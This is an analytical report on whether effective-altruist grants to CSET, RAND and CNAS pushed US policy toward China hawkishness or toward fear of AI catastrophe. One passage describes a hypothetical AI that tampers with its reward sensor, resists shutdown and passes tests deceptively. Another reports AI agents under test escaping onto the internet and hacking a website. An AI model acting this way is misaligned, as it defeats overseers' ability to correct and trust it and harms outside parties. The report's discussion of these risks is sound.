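# Did Effective-Altruist Money Push US Security Think Tanks Toward China Hawkishness or Toward Fear of AI Catastrophe?

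## The funder, the think tanks and the question

Since 2019 a foundation close to the effective altruism movement has paid for much of the work on artificial intelligence (AI) at a handful of American security think tanks. The foundation was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, when it became Coefficient Giving. Its grantees include the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, RAND, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Their researchers advise the officials who make American policy on chips, weapons and China. Two groups of critics say the money skewed that policy, but they disagree about the direction.

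### Effective altruism and Open Philanthropy

Effective altruism (EA) is a loose movement whose members use evidence to compare causes and try to do the most good they can per dollar or hour. Its founding idea came from the philosopher Peter Singer in 1972. Most people agree that they should ruin their clothes to save a drowning child, and Singer argued that they should also give up comforts to save lives abroad, because distance makes no moral difference. According to an AFP explainer in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance in 2007 to start GiveWell, which studies how much good charities do. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give away at least a tenth of their income.

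Longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a key moral priority of our time, connects that programme to AI. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, a column defending the movement, Singer explains how some members reasoned that if humanity dies out, every later generation is lost too, so preventing extinction outweighs any nearer concern. They counted nuclear war, engineered pandemics and the possibility of a machine far more intelligent than its makers as threats of this size. Many effective altruists never accepted this reasoning, or accepted it only in part. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that AI safety now gets the most emphasis but that global health and development has for years received much more money, according to Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026).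 Robinson has an interest in presenting the movement as broader than AI, but the claim can be checked against grant records.

Open Philanthropy's money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and later the software company Asana, and his wife, Cari Tuna. They give through a foundation called Good Ventures, which has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell and became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). For most of the years since, its employees worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures", according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). Other donors have recently joined, giving more than $100 million in 2024, but Coefficient Giving's *Dustin Moskovitz* page still lists him and Tuna as the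 main funders.

Karnofsky, the GiveWell founder, also wrote Open Philanthropy's case for working on AI. In May 2016 Karnofsky (2016) defined "transformative AI" in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* as AI that sets off a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The same month, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he put the chance of such AI within twenty years at 10% or more. He then judged the cause by the three tests that the foundation applies to everything it funds: importance, neglectedness and tractability. He argued that the stakes were so high that even a one-in-ten chance made AI more important than any other policy cause the foundation had examined. He also found few funders working on the risks. His biggest doubt had long been tractability, meaning whether money could achieve anything,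 but talks with researchers persuaded him that work on some of the technical problems could start straight away.

Karnofsky worried mainly that authoritarians or terrorists might misuse powerful AI, and that a system pursuing badly specified goals might cause an accident on a global scale. He did not think such an accident very likely, and he thought neither danger applied to the AI of 2016. He wrote that regulation at that point would probably do harm, and he worried that paying people to think about misuse would reward them for attracting attention to it. He wanted institutions that could give credible public advice on whether and when governments should step in, even if the advice was to stay out. He also conceded that his own circle, including the EA community, might be an "echo chamber" on the subject.

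### What a security think tank does, and who these are

A security think tank is a research organisation, usually a nonprofit, that studies defence, intelligence and foreign policy for policymakers. Its researchers publish reports, brief officials and congressional staff, and testify at hearings. Many of them have served in government or will do so later. Officials listen partly because few offices in the Pentagon or Congress can spare someone for six months to work out how many advanced chips a Chinese laboratory can buy, and partly because the researchers know how government works and present themselves as neutral. CSET's *Funding Policy* promises that the centre does not "advocate for policies", but adds that its publications may include researchers' assessments of actions that would promote security. In practice this leaves a good deal of room for recommendations.

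**CSET** opened at Georgetown in early 2019 on an Open Philanthropy grant, which makes it the clearest case of a think tank that owes its existence to the funder. Its first director was Jason Matheny, who had led IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Open Philanthropy's staff explained on the grant page, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, that they believed Matheny was unusually attentive to the risks of new technology and thought national security officials were too fixated on technological superiority. Yet the founding team also included William Hannas, a former CIA officer who had been the lead analyst of Chinese science and technology at the agency's open-source arm, and Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy and then studied the Chinese AI ecosystem in Beijing. Toner now runs the centre, and the work listed on CSET's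 *Helen Toner* page includes testimony on Chinese AI to a congressional commission in 2019 and a series of papers on AI safety. Both of the concerns that critics now argue over, China and AI risk, were therefore present at CSET from its first year.

**RAND** is far older and larger. It started in 1946 as a research project for the US Army Air Forces and became an independent nonprofit in 1948. Its analysts are best known for helping develop the theory of nuclear deterrence, and they still do classified research for the government, according to RAND's FAQ. RAND also runs four federally sponsored research centres, three for the military and one for homeland security. Philanthropic money pays for research on questions that are too new or too large for those clients. RAND lists Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures among the supporters of its division that covers AI, along with Jaan Tallinn, a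 co-developer of Skype who also gives to EA causes. The division has centres on AI and security, the geopolitics of advanced AI, and China. RAND credits donors with supporting the division as a whole and does not specify which centres they fund.

**CNAS**, which Michèle Flournoy and Kurt Campbell founded in Washington in 2007, works on defence and foreign policy, and many of its people have gone into government. Its report *Technology Roulette*, by former Secretary of the Navy Richard Danzig, argues that a lead in technology is not the same as security because it does nothing to prevent accidents. Open Philanthropy paid for outreach about the report and used its argument to justify the CSET grant. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) lists CNAS among the organisations that had taken Open Philanthropy's money.

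Unlike the other three, the **Horizon Institute for Public Service** mainly recruits fellows with knowledge of emerging technology and places them in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

These organisations depend on the foundation to different degrees, so an accusation that fits one may fit another badly. Open Philanthropy is the only donor in the top bracket of CSET's list, for gifts of $10 million or more, and CSET has called the foundation its main funder. Nvidia, which sells the chips at the centre of the export debate, is in the lowest bracket, below $15,000. RAND has more than 380 funders, and government agencies and other institutions sponsor most of its research, according to RAND's *How We're Funded*. If Coefficient Giving withdrew, CSET would face a crisis, while RAND would probably lose much of one division's work but continue operating.

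### Existential risk, compute, export controls and the race

An existential risk is a risk that something will kill humanity or permanently ruin its future. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Existential risks from artificial intelligence* argues that a system much more intelligent than people might gain a decisive advantage over them, and that its behaviour might happen to be incompatible with their well-being. This argument does not assume that the machine is malicious or conscious. Karnofsky offered a more concrete version. Engineers often train a system by giving it a numerical reward for good results. A capable enough system could collect the maximum reward by tampering with the sensor that reports the reward, and could then resist any attempt to switch it off or repair it. It might also pass every test beforehand, because it could not carry out the plan until it was out in the world.

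Catastrophic risk is a wider term than existential risk. It covers mass-casualty harm whether or not humanity's survival is at stake, including a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen. Security officials worried about biological weapons long before effective altruism existed, so a RAND paper on AI and pathogens is weak evidence that effective altruists brought fears of an AI apocalypse into security research. A paper on machines escaping human control would be much stronger evidence.

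Compute means the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI systems. Training a leading model takes many thousands of these chips working together for weeks or months. Software and research ideas can cross borders in seconds, but chips are physical objects that a government can count, tax or stop at the border. A few firms make them in a few places, using machines from even fewer suppliers. Compute governance means steering AI by controlling or tracking who has this hardware.

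Export controls are government limits on selling goods or technology abroad. Here the goods are advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and the restricted buyers are mostly Chinese. A company that wants to sell a controlled item must ask the US Commerce Department for a licence, which the department can refuse. Washington also claims authority over some goods that foreign firms make with American technology, without which the controls would be much easier to evade.

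People with different fears can support chip export controls. An official who wants the United States to dominate China in AI has a clear reason to restrict chip exports. Someone who fears an uncontrolled AI may support the same rule because it concentrates the hardware in countries that might later agree to regulate AI, or because it limits how many actors control the most dangerous systems. In this report, China hawkishness means favouring measures meant to hold China back technologically or secure US dominance over it. It is hard to infer from support for export controls alone, so the reasons people gave and the other policies they supported also matter.

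Race framing describes AI as a contest between the United States and China that one side must win, a stronger claim than that the two countries compete, which hardly anyone disputes. Hawks use "racing" for something to win, but Karnofsky used it in 2016 for something to avoid, since institutions that hurry to deploy powerful systems may skimp on precautions. The RAND paper *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) accepts the rivalry without the framing. It argues that the approach of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that matches people across most intellectual work, will raise tension between Washington and Beijing. It also argues that the two will still have to cooperate on dangers that neither can manage alone, such as rogue groups building new weapons of mass destruction. As a precedent, it cites the November 2024 agreement in which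 both countries' leaders accepted that humans, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons.

### Two accusations and three meanings of "pushed"

Some critics say the foundation's money brought fear of an AI apocalypse into national security policy, while others say it turned worry about AI safety into chip export controls and talk of a race with China.

Both charges could be true. Matsakis reported in 2023 that some of the new Washington groups, most of them linked to EA, were pressing for limits on advanced models or for tighter restrictions on chip exports to China. One person can also hold both concerns. In RAND's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security* (2026), Matan Chorev, who directs the RAND division that Coefficient Giving supports, discussed American and Chinese power in AI and then warned that failing to prepare could be catastrophic for humanity. But Chorev had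 spent a career in national security strategy and diplomacy, most recently at the State Department, and an interview cannot show where he acquired either view.

Much of the disagreement is about what "pushed" means. It can mean that a grant led analysts to conclusions they would not otherwise have reached. Showing this would require evidence of the same person's views before and after the grant, or testimony about pressure from the funder. CSET and RAND both insist on their independence, and their policies are some evidence of it, but they do not show how people behaved. Funders can also have a subtler influence, on which questions researchers study. RAND says its topics and questions are "largely driven by client and grantmaker requests", even if its answers are not.

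A funder can also influence think tanks through selection, without changing anyone's mind. It finds people who already hold a view, or who already work on a neglected subject, and gives them salaries, colleagues and a platform in Washington. The founding of CSET is an example. Open Philanthropy's staff chose a director, Matheny, whose concerns they believed they shared, and wrote that they would have to reconsider their support if he left. He left for the Biden White House and later took the top job at RAND. But the foundation was not selecting for Matheny alone. In 2021, with Dewey Murdick in charge, it enlarged its grant, bringing CSET's total funding to more than $100 million over the years to 2025.

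The most ambitious meaning is that the money led the government to adopt policies it would not otherwise have adopted. CSET announced in 2021 that the White House, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and a national commission on AI had cited its research, and that former staff were working at the National Security Council. This is good evidence that CSET had access to officials but poor evidence that it changed their decisions, because officials also cite reports that support what they have already decided. To test this, researchers have to reconstruct a particular decision step by step and see whether the think tank's work altered it, a method social scientists call process tracing.

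A funder could succeed in one of these senses and fail in the others. It might give a hawkish analyst a larger audience without changing what the analyst wrote, and the Commerce Department might have restricted the chips anyway. Grant records and staff lists are therefore mainly evidence of who gets heard, and publications are mainly evidence of what researchers conclude. Evidence of any effect on policy has to come from the history of particular rules.

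## The two accusations and the replies to them

Politico's October 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, traced Open Philanthropy's money to fellows in Senate offices and researchers at RAND, CSET and CNAS. It concluded that this network was pushing policymakers to put the risk of an AI apocalypse at the top of their agenda. Five months earlier, the socialist magazine Jacobin had accused many of the same people of pushing the White House into a cold war with China. Below, Politico's accusation is called the doom charge and Jacobin's the hawk charge.

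### The doom charge

The critics Politico quoted mostly worried about the harm AI already does, and their complaints had nothing to do with China. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that talk of extinction would distract lawmakers from biased software, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the extinction scenarios "speculative science fiction". He also compared the foundation's network with the one that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had built in Washington by paying for well-placed people.

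Whether fear of extinction crowds out other concerns depends on how much attention Congress can give AI. Venkatasubramanian argued that lawmakers take up a technology once and then move on, so advocates get "one shot". Jeffrey Hiday, a RAND spokesman, replied that analysts can discuss catastrophic risks alongside everything else AI might do. That is a fair answer for analysts, who can write two papers, but a weaker one for a Senate committee with a single bill to draft, which was the case Venkatasubramanian had in mind.

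Critics who said the money spread fear of AI catastrophe also raised the question of self-interest. Several experts in the network favoured requiring companies to get a government licence before building advanced AI. Raji argued that only a few firms could meet the terms, so a licence would entrench them, and two of the firms most likely to benefit, OpenAI and Anthropic, had close ties to the foundation. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. He told Politico that any returns would go back into philanthropy. Mike Levine, a spokesman for the foundation, said that rules aimed at the most advanced models would burden the richest companies and spare small ones. He and Raji may both be right, since a licence could cost OpenAI a lot of money and still stop a start-up from competing with it. A donor who plans to give away the profits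 could still misjudge which effect is larger.

CSET and RAND gave Politico their usual assurances of independence, and CNAS said that it takes no institutional positions. Levine added that many of the foundation's AI grantees do not share its concern about catastrophe. In ChinaTalk's *CSET*, a member of the centre said that Open Philanthropy wanted trustworthy, nonpartisan information, not advocacy. One would expect these statements whether or not the charge was true. More useful evidence comes from a document, last updated in August 2022, in which Open Philanthropy said that the Horizon fellowship would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks. The same document promised ideological diversity and required no particular worldview, and Open Philanthropy and Horizon both told Politico that they do not screen for beliefs about long-term AI risk. At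 most, this suggests a preference in recruitment, not that anyone told the fellows what to think once they had arrived.

In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, extended the accusation of influence from Congress to the whole American public. He wrote on X that effective altruist billionaires had manufactured distrust of AI through a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He cited a figure of $1 billion from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a writer who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with AI risk. He also cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

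Neither number gives Sacks's case much support. The billion dollars covers everything that a handful of donors have spent on existential risk from AI, so it doesn't show what a security think tank did with its share. The poll compares two countries that differ in almost every respect, and Sacks offered no figures from before the money arrived. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, offered a better test when he told Roytburg that most people fear cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers the donors talk about. If he is right, the donors have changed public opinion very little, though he cited no survey. Adelstein also pointed out that a rich person's agreement with a claim is no evidence against it.

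The attacks grew louder in September 2026. Singer traces them to events that began in July, when OpenAI disclosed that AI agents under test had got out onto the internet and hacked another company's website. In September an Anthropic employee resigned with a warning that AI might kill everyone within the decade, and three days later the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. The Defense Department then posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Curi and Caputo obtained a memo that was circulating in the White House the following week, which they report in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (2026). Its author accused the movement of having "built the AI-doom pipeline" and of preferring foreigners to citizens and shrimp to families.

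A Trump political adviser who does not work at the White House wrote this memo, though some press accounts have called it a White House memo. It mainly attacked the movement, which it portrayed as a cultish fringe group, and named Amodei among the people who had built the network. It also mentioned his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, and her marriage to the former head of a philanthropy concerned with AI safety. Both Amodeis say they are not effective altruists. Curi and Caputo's account mentions no think tank or paper, so the memo is evidence about the politics of the accusation in 2026 but provides almost none about whether grants changed anyone's analysis.

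The movement has responded mostly by explaining itself. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP that its ideas are strange enough for people to misunderstand honestly, as Khaleej Times reported. But at the movement's New York conference, Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher, said that without the early advocates nobody would take AI risk seriously today. He was praising the movement for the same influence that critics of its AI warnings accuse it of having. *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, an Economist editorial republished by Hindustan Times, called the administration's attacks too crude and credited effective altruists with foreseeing AI's progress, but agreed with critics that the movement's moral arithmetic leads to some odd conclusions.

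### The hawk charge

Jacob Davis accused longtermists of promoting hawkishness toward China in May 2023, in Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China*. He argued that they had been "key players" in President Biden's October 2022 decision to restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Other commentators had attributed the decision to ordinary protectionism and hostility to China. Davis thought they had missed a motive, the fear that an authoritarian government would obtain very powerful AI.

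Davis's evidence was careers and public statements. Jason Matheny, who had worked on existential risk at Oxford before he founded CSET, sat on a national commission that urged the United States to stay two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. In 2020 he asked a House committee for international controls on the machines that make such chips, and he later took a senior technology post in the White House. Saif Khan wrote repeatedly in favour of controls at CSET and joined the National Security Council in 2021. Davis concluded that even if longtermists had not produced the rule, it bore "the stamp of their enthusiastic approval". By February 2024 he was making a stronger claim, writing in Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* that the controls gave every sign of having been "carefully directed" by CSET.

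A list like this shows that people who wanted the policy were in a position to advance it, but not that the policy depended on them. Davis looked for longtermists among the supporters of chip controls and found some, but he would also have needed to ask how many supporters had no such connection. One of his own examples counts against him, because Kevin Wolf, whom he names among CSET's leading advocates of restrictions, ran export administration at the Commerce Department from 2010 to 2017, before CSET existed. Davis also quotes the government's explanation of the rule, which refers to Chinese supercomputers used for weapons design and surveillance. He thinks it echoes CSET's language, but an official could worry about weapons and surveillance without ever having thought about runaway AI.

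The hawk charge also contains part of the doom charge, because Davis said that worry about catastrophe had made effective altruists hawks. If nobody at the funded think tanks had feared powerful AI, his explanation would be wrong, although CSET might still have been hawkish for other reasons.

### The charge of surrender to China

Conservatives have made the reverse complaint. In *'Effective Altruists' Want China To Win The AI Race*, a commentary for the Daily Caller News Foundation, Erwin of the campaign group Americans for Tax Reform compared effective altruists to the hippies who wanted the West to scrap its nuclear weapons. He argued that licences, oversight and international agreements would slow American firms while Huawei and other Chinese companies pressed ahead. Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that the administration takes much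 the same position, saying the safety worldview would leave America behind in the AI race. Yáñez-Richards quotes Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, comparing effective altruism to Marxism-Leninism. In his account, a small enlightened group claims special knowledge of humanity's probable future and restrains everyone else for their own good.

Erwin's most specific claim is that Senator Richard Blumenthal's plan to license AI companies was the brainchild of a fellow paid with effective altruist money. Politico had found that a Horizon fellow worked on AI in Blumenthal's office, but the senator's spokesman would not say whether the fellow had helped with the plan, and insisted that Blumenthal makes his own decisions. Erwin gives no evidence that the fellow helped. He also leaves out chip export controls, the policy on which Davis built his whole case,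 and which is hard to reconcile with wanting China to win.

Davis and Erwin cannot both be right about what effective altruists want, but each may be right about one policy. A licence slows American companies, and a chip ban slows Chinese ones. Someone who wanted to slow the most advanced AI everywhere would support both, and would look like a hawk to Davis because of the chip ban and an appeaser to Erwin because of the licence.

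### From fear of AI to denying China chips

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in 2026, traces the ideas that connect AI risk to chip policy. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, some officials came to believe that AGI was imminent and would arrive suddenly, and that the first country to build it would gain lasting dominance. Transformer names CSET and RAND among the groups that seem to have shaped their thinking. It also discloses that Coefficient Giving is its own main funder and pays for the programme that employs the author. The foundation has therefore paid for one of the fuller criticisms of race framing, including an account of its own part in it, which is evidence against the claim that its grantees all say what it wants.

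The argument for denying chips can be written out in six steps.

1. AI that could transform economies and warfare may arrive within a few years.
2. Nobody can build it without very large numbers of advanced chips.
3. The United States and its allies control the supply of those chips and of the machines that make them.
4. So, by refusing to sell, Washington can delay a Chinese system.
5. Delaying a Chinese system makes a catastrophe less likely.
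6. So Washington should refuse to sell.

Steps 1 to 3 are claims about technology and industry. Step 4 follows from them only if smuggling, Chinese factories and more efficient software do not fill the gap. Even then, steps 1 to 4 do not show that slowing China makes the world safer, so step 5 needs its own defence. Supporters of the controls have two.

One defence concerns who ends up in charge. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, Amodei wrote that if China could not get millions of chips, the United States and its allies might temporarily be the only ones with the most powerful AI. Because AI can help to build better AI, he thought this temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". In a 2024 essay he had proposed that democracies scale up quickly, keep key chips from their rivals, and then offer those rivals a share of the benefits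 if they gave up the contest. Transformer notes that he credited the idea to a RAND draft. This is a very direct link between a funded think tank and the view of AI as a race, although it runs to a company's chief executive and not to the Commerce Department.

The other defence is that a longer lead reduces the risk of accidents. A developer with a two-year lead can stop to investigate a system that behaves oddly, whereas one with a competitor a month behind has little time to test it. Denying the competitor chips would buy that time. Karnofsky's worry in 2016 that rivals in a hurry would skimp on precautions supports this argument, but it supports a truce equally well.

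Someone who fears AI catastrophe may instead favor cooperation with China if they believe that an AI that escapes control is equally deadly whoever built it. In that case, an American victory offers no protection, and safety depends on the least careful builder. If they also believe that a China cut off from American chips will hurry, trust Washington less and share less about its own accidents, then step 5 fails and their fear of catastrophe becomes a reason for talks with Beijing. Chips would still matter to them, because an agreement would need something inspectors could count, but Beijing would have to agree to the inspections.

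Part of the dispute is about whether China is racing to build AGI. The country's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI, according to Transformer, and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. In its five-year plan of March 2026, the government promises only to explore paths towards AGI. Beijing has not moved to gather the country's computing power in one place, as a state race for AGI would require. If Chinese leaders are not racing, American controls might persuade them to start. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America heard a Chinese participant at a Shanghai conference say that Washington's talk of global dominance had made it very hard to argue for safety rules in China. That is only one remark, and several Chinese companies say they are pursuing AGI. They invest a fraction of what American firms spend, but this is weak evidence about their intentions, because a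 shortage of chips is one reason for the gap.

The October 2022 export controls could also affect the risk of war, and *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China*, a post by a member of the movement, gives reasons the risk could rise or fall. When two economies separate, a conflict does less damage to each one's supply chains, which could make war more likely. But if the most dangerous moment comes when a rising power overtakes an established one, controls that delay that moment could make war less likely. The author could not tell which effect was larger, and so could not say whether the controls raised or lowered existential risk.

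A little arithmetic helps to locate the disagreement. Suppose a policy lowers the chance of Chinese domination through AI by *c* percentage points and raises the chance that somebody loses control of an AI by *m* points. Call the harm of the first outcome *D* and of the second *X*. Leaving war aside, the policy reduces the expected harm only if

*c* × *D* > *m* × *X*.

Someone who thinks the two outcomes are equally bad will accept the policy whenever *c* is larger than *m*. Someone who thinks extinction is ten times worse will accept it only if it lowers the risk of domination by more than ten points for every point of extinction risk it adds.

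Effective altruists have argued over these quantities on their own online forum. One participant thought racing would be wrong even if there were only a 5% chance that alignment, getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, turns out to be hard. Another answered that many supporters of racing regard a superintelligence loyal to the Chinese government as about as bad as one loyal to nobody, so a chance above 5% of the first would outweigh the second. The first participant disagreed that the two were equally bad, since China's values presumably include people being alive and mostly happy. Both compared total probabilities, but the inequality depends on how much a given policy changes each one, which neither tried to estimate.

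A crash programme to build AGI first would almost certainly raise the risk of AI catastrophe, because it works by speeding up development. The effect of refusing to sell chips to China is unclear. If the resulting lead allows more time for testing, the refusal lowers that risk and makes sense whether one worries more about China or about AI catastrophe. If it makes China hurry, the risk may rise. So a person can consistently support chip controls and oppose an American race to AGI.

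The Trump administration still aims to beat China, but several of its officials no longer believe AGI is close, and their policy changed along with that belief. Sacks now defines victory as a world that runs on American technology, which means selling chips widely, and he would rather have Chinese systems run on American hardware than see China make its own. Fear of AGI is therefore an important part of the case for denying China chips, although the older argument about weapons design can be made without it.

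The other evidence concerns how those ahead in AI behave. In September 2026 the heads of several American AI companies asked for slower development, and The Economist's editors report that OpenAI dropped the release of its latest model after worrying tests. The president told Nvidia's chief executive that the danger was "a hoax", and his allies resist caution because they say China might catch up. The companies' conduct gives some support to the idea that being ahead makes developers more careful. The government's conduct gives very little, and the government would have to stop any company that was unwilling to wait. Step 5 is therefore the weak point. Without a reason to expect caution from the leading country, fear of accidents does not justify chip denial, and the argument rests only on fear of Chinese dominance.

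### The dispute inside the movement

Davis's first article set off an argument on the same forum. The member who posted it there thought it raised a real dilemma, since many effective altruists want to prevent both an AI catastrophe and a war between great powers. The person who replied in most detail rejected Davis's claim that the controls wrecked supply chains and failed to hold back Chinese AI. They pointed out that China makes at most about a tenth of the world's chips, that the rule does nothing to stop factories elsewhere, and that most of those factories had capacity to spare. They added that the gap between the best chips and those China could buy would widen. But they agreed that CSET had been a major contributor to the controls, and found the rise in tension between China and the West fairly concerning.

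Others objected that Davis had counted Eric Schmidt, who chaired the national commission on AI, as a key longtermist. Several participants answered that Schmidt had never expressed the view that the far future is a moral priority, and seemed to regard AI much as an earlier generation regarded the atomic bomb, as a dangerous weapon that America should have first. One critic called this reply a convenient way to disown people whose actions turn out badly, and noted that organisations which began with longtermist money had repeatedly ended up as competitors in AI. The charge that effective-altruist money encouraged hawkishness toward China looks much stronger if Schmidt's commission counts as a longtermist body than if it was a project of the technology industry and the Pentagon.

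People discussed CSET again in late 2024, after a congressional commission on China proposed a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build AGI. One participant said that the commission had clearly ignored effective altruists, most of whom think arms races are bad. Another thought the movement was partly to blame. He had heard that people close to the foundation had been hawkish for years, but he called this a rumour with a 50% chance of being true. Someone then checked the commission's witnesses and found only one organisation with ties to the movement, CSET, which had testified twice. On a quick reading, neither testimony clearly supported or opposed a race.

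A participant who remembered CSET's early years gave a very different account. Under Matheny, he said, the centre was known in Washington for calming fears of China. Its researchers showed that Chinese AI was less advanced than officials believed, and effective altruists supported the work partly because exaggerated fears could start an arms race. The reply was that export controls are about as hawkish as technology policy gets, and that their advocates wrote mostly about beating China. The defender conceded that CSET, though generally against escalation, had been less so in its work on controls. He thought some of those involved had liked the controls because they set China back without speeding America up.

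These are memories and impressions, many of them anonymous, and they prove little about CSET. But they show that people sympathetic to the funder disagreed about which way its best-known grantee had pushed. A possible explanation comes from Helen Toner, who told Wiblin, the host of a podcast popular in the movement, that there had been very little agreement on what the export controls were for, because people in Washington could unite around hurting China without settling what they hoped to achieve.

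Some forum participants suggested that effective altruists had become hawkish after moving to Washington, where it is damaging to sound friendly to China and hard to get people to consider the view that AI will be enormously powerful but there is no hurry to beat China to it. If they were right, the think tanks and their clients changed the people the foundation sent, which is the reverse of what both accusations claim.

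### What each account predicts

Each accusation can be tested by asking what we would expect to find if it were true. Two other possible explanations are selection and that the money had no effect because the think tanks would have said much the same without it. The possibility of no effect is especially serious for the hawk charge, since China published its plan to lead the world in AI in 2017, two years before CSET opened, and by 2018 Mark Zuckerberg was warning the Senate that regulation would let Chinese companies get ahead.

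The table leaves out Erwin's charge because CSET's work on chip controls already contradicts the charge's one distinctive prediction, that funded analysts would resist measures against China. If Washington changed the effective altruists, the main sign would be that their writing on China became more hawkish the longer they spent there, whoever was paying them.

| Evidence | Doom charge | Hawk charge | Selection | No effect |
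|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant terms | Grants require or reward work on catastrophe, above all loss of control | Grants pay for work on chips or on competition with China, even where the stated aim is safety | Broad grants with few conditions, made to people whose views the foundation knew | Support for work that was already under way or that other donors would have paid for |
| Staff moves | People from AI safety take policy jobs and raise extinction there | The same people take posts with influence over chip rules and press for stricter ones | Appointees' views are on record before the foundation backs them | Officials with and without ties to the foundation favour the same policies |
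| Publications | Loss of control takes up a growing share, at the expense of present harms | Authors use the danger of powerful AI as a reason to hold China back | Individual authors' conclusions stay the same while their output and audience grow | The mix of topics and conclusions matches that of think tanks with other funders |
| Timing | Warnings of catastrophe appear after the grants and before ChatGPT made them common | Calls for chip controls follow the grants and come before official interest | The views come before the grants, and the prominence comes after | Views shift at all think tanks together, after events such as China's 2017 plan |
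| Behaviour under pressure | Analysts keep warning of catastrophe while the White House mocks it, and stop if the money does | Analysts defend chip controls after Washington loosens them, and soften if the funder does | Analysts hold their position whatever the White House or the funder wants | Analysts move with the administration, or with the rest of their field |

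## Grant records and the funder's stated aims

Open Philanthropy published short pages about its grants, usually giving the sum, the purpose and the name of the staff member who recommended the grant. Good Ventures, which supplies most of the funds, repeats many of these pages on its own site, and tax filings name Good Ventures as the donor. The pages sometimes change after the award. Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance* first listed a 2022 grant as $4,816,710. Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance* now lists it as $5,149,398 and notes a change in April 2024. Totals in old press reports can therefore differ from totals calculated today without either being wrong.

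### What CSET, RAND and CNAS received

Most of CSET's money came in two large grants, which Politico reported as $55 million before CSET's launch in 2019 and $42 million in 2021. These total $97 million, but CSET announced a total of more than $100 million. Politico left out an $8 million general support grant from January 2021, which Good Ventures lists separately. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* also puts the second large grant at $38.92 million, about $3 million less than CSET's figure, and does not explain the difference. The amounts on the three grant pages total $101.92 million.

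RAND's total is harder to work out because the foundation has made at least seven gifts since April 2023, several of them with almost the same title. The first was $5.5 million, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*. The largest gift for AI work was $10.5 million in October 2023, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. For a separate biosecurity gift, Politico reported $10 million in May 2023, while Good Ventures lists $14 million. The foundation probably enlarged the gift and changed the page, as it did for CNAS, but this page has no revision note.

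Tax filings offer a partial check. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, a profile compiled from those filings, shows nine grants from Good Ventures in 2023 and 2024, totaling $39,333,334. The gifts the foundation itself dates to those years total $33.5 million with the lower biosecurity figure and $37.5 million with the higher one. Another $6 million gift came some time after July 2024. If Good Ventures paid it that year, the totals rise to $39.5 million and $43.5 million. The $39.5 million total nearly matches the filings, but that could be luck, because a foundation can announce a gift in one year and pay part of it in another. The last digits of the filed total look like a third of a round sum, which suggests that Good Ventures paid at least one gift in instalments. On any of these counts, RAND received between $33 million and $44 million for those two years.

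CNAS received much less, and its early grants were small. Open Philanthropy recommended $116,744 for work on AI and security by CNAS researcher Paul Scharre, which Politico dates to 2020. Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Risks from Militarized AI* records $101,187 in 2021 for a working group of American, Russian, Chinese and European experts to look for confidence-building measures, which are steps that reduce the risk of states misreading each other and going to war by mistake. The foundation also renewed its support for Richard Danzig's outreach on *Technology Roulette* so that he could present the argument to national security leaders abroad, according to Open Philanthropy. Two much larger grants for AI policy followed.

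The table lists the grants whose sums the foundation or Good Ventures has published.

| Recipient and date | Sum | Purpose | Who controls the spending | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, January 2019 | $55 million over five years | Launch of the centre | CSET | Open Philanthropy |
| CSET, January 2021 | $8 million | General support, especially for AI and security | CSET | Good Ventures |
| CSET, August 2021 | $38.92 million over three years | General support, with the same emphasis | CSET | Good Ventures |
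| RAND, April 2023 | $5.5 million | Policy training programme and research fund | RAND's chief executive | Good Ventures |
| RAND, May 2023 | $14 million (Politico: $10 million) | Biosecurity research and training | RAND's chief executive | Good Ventures |
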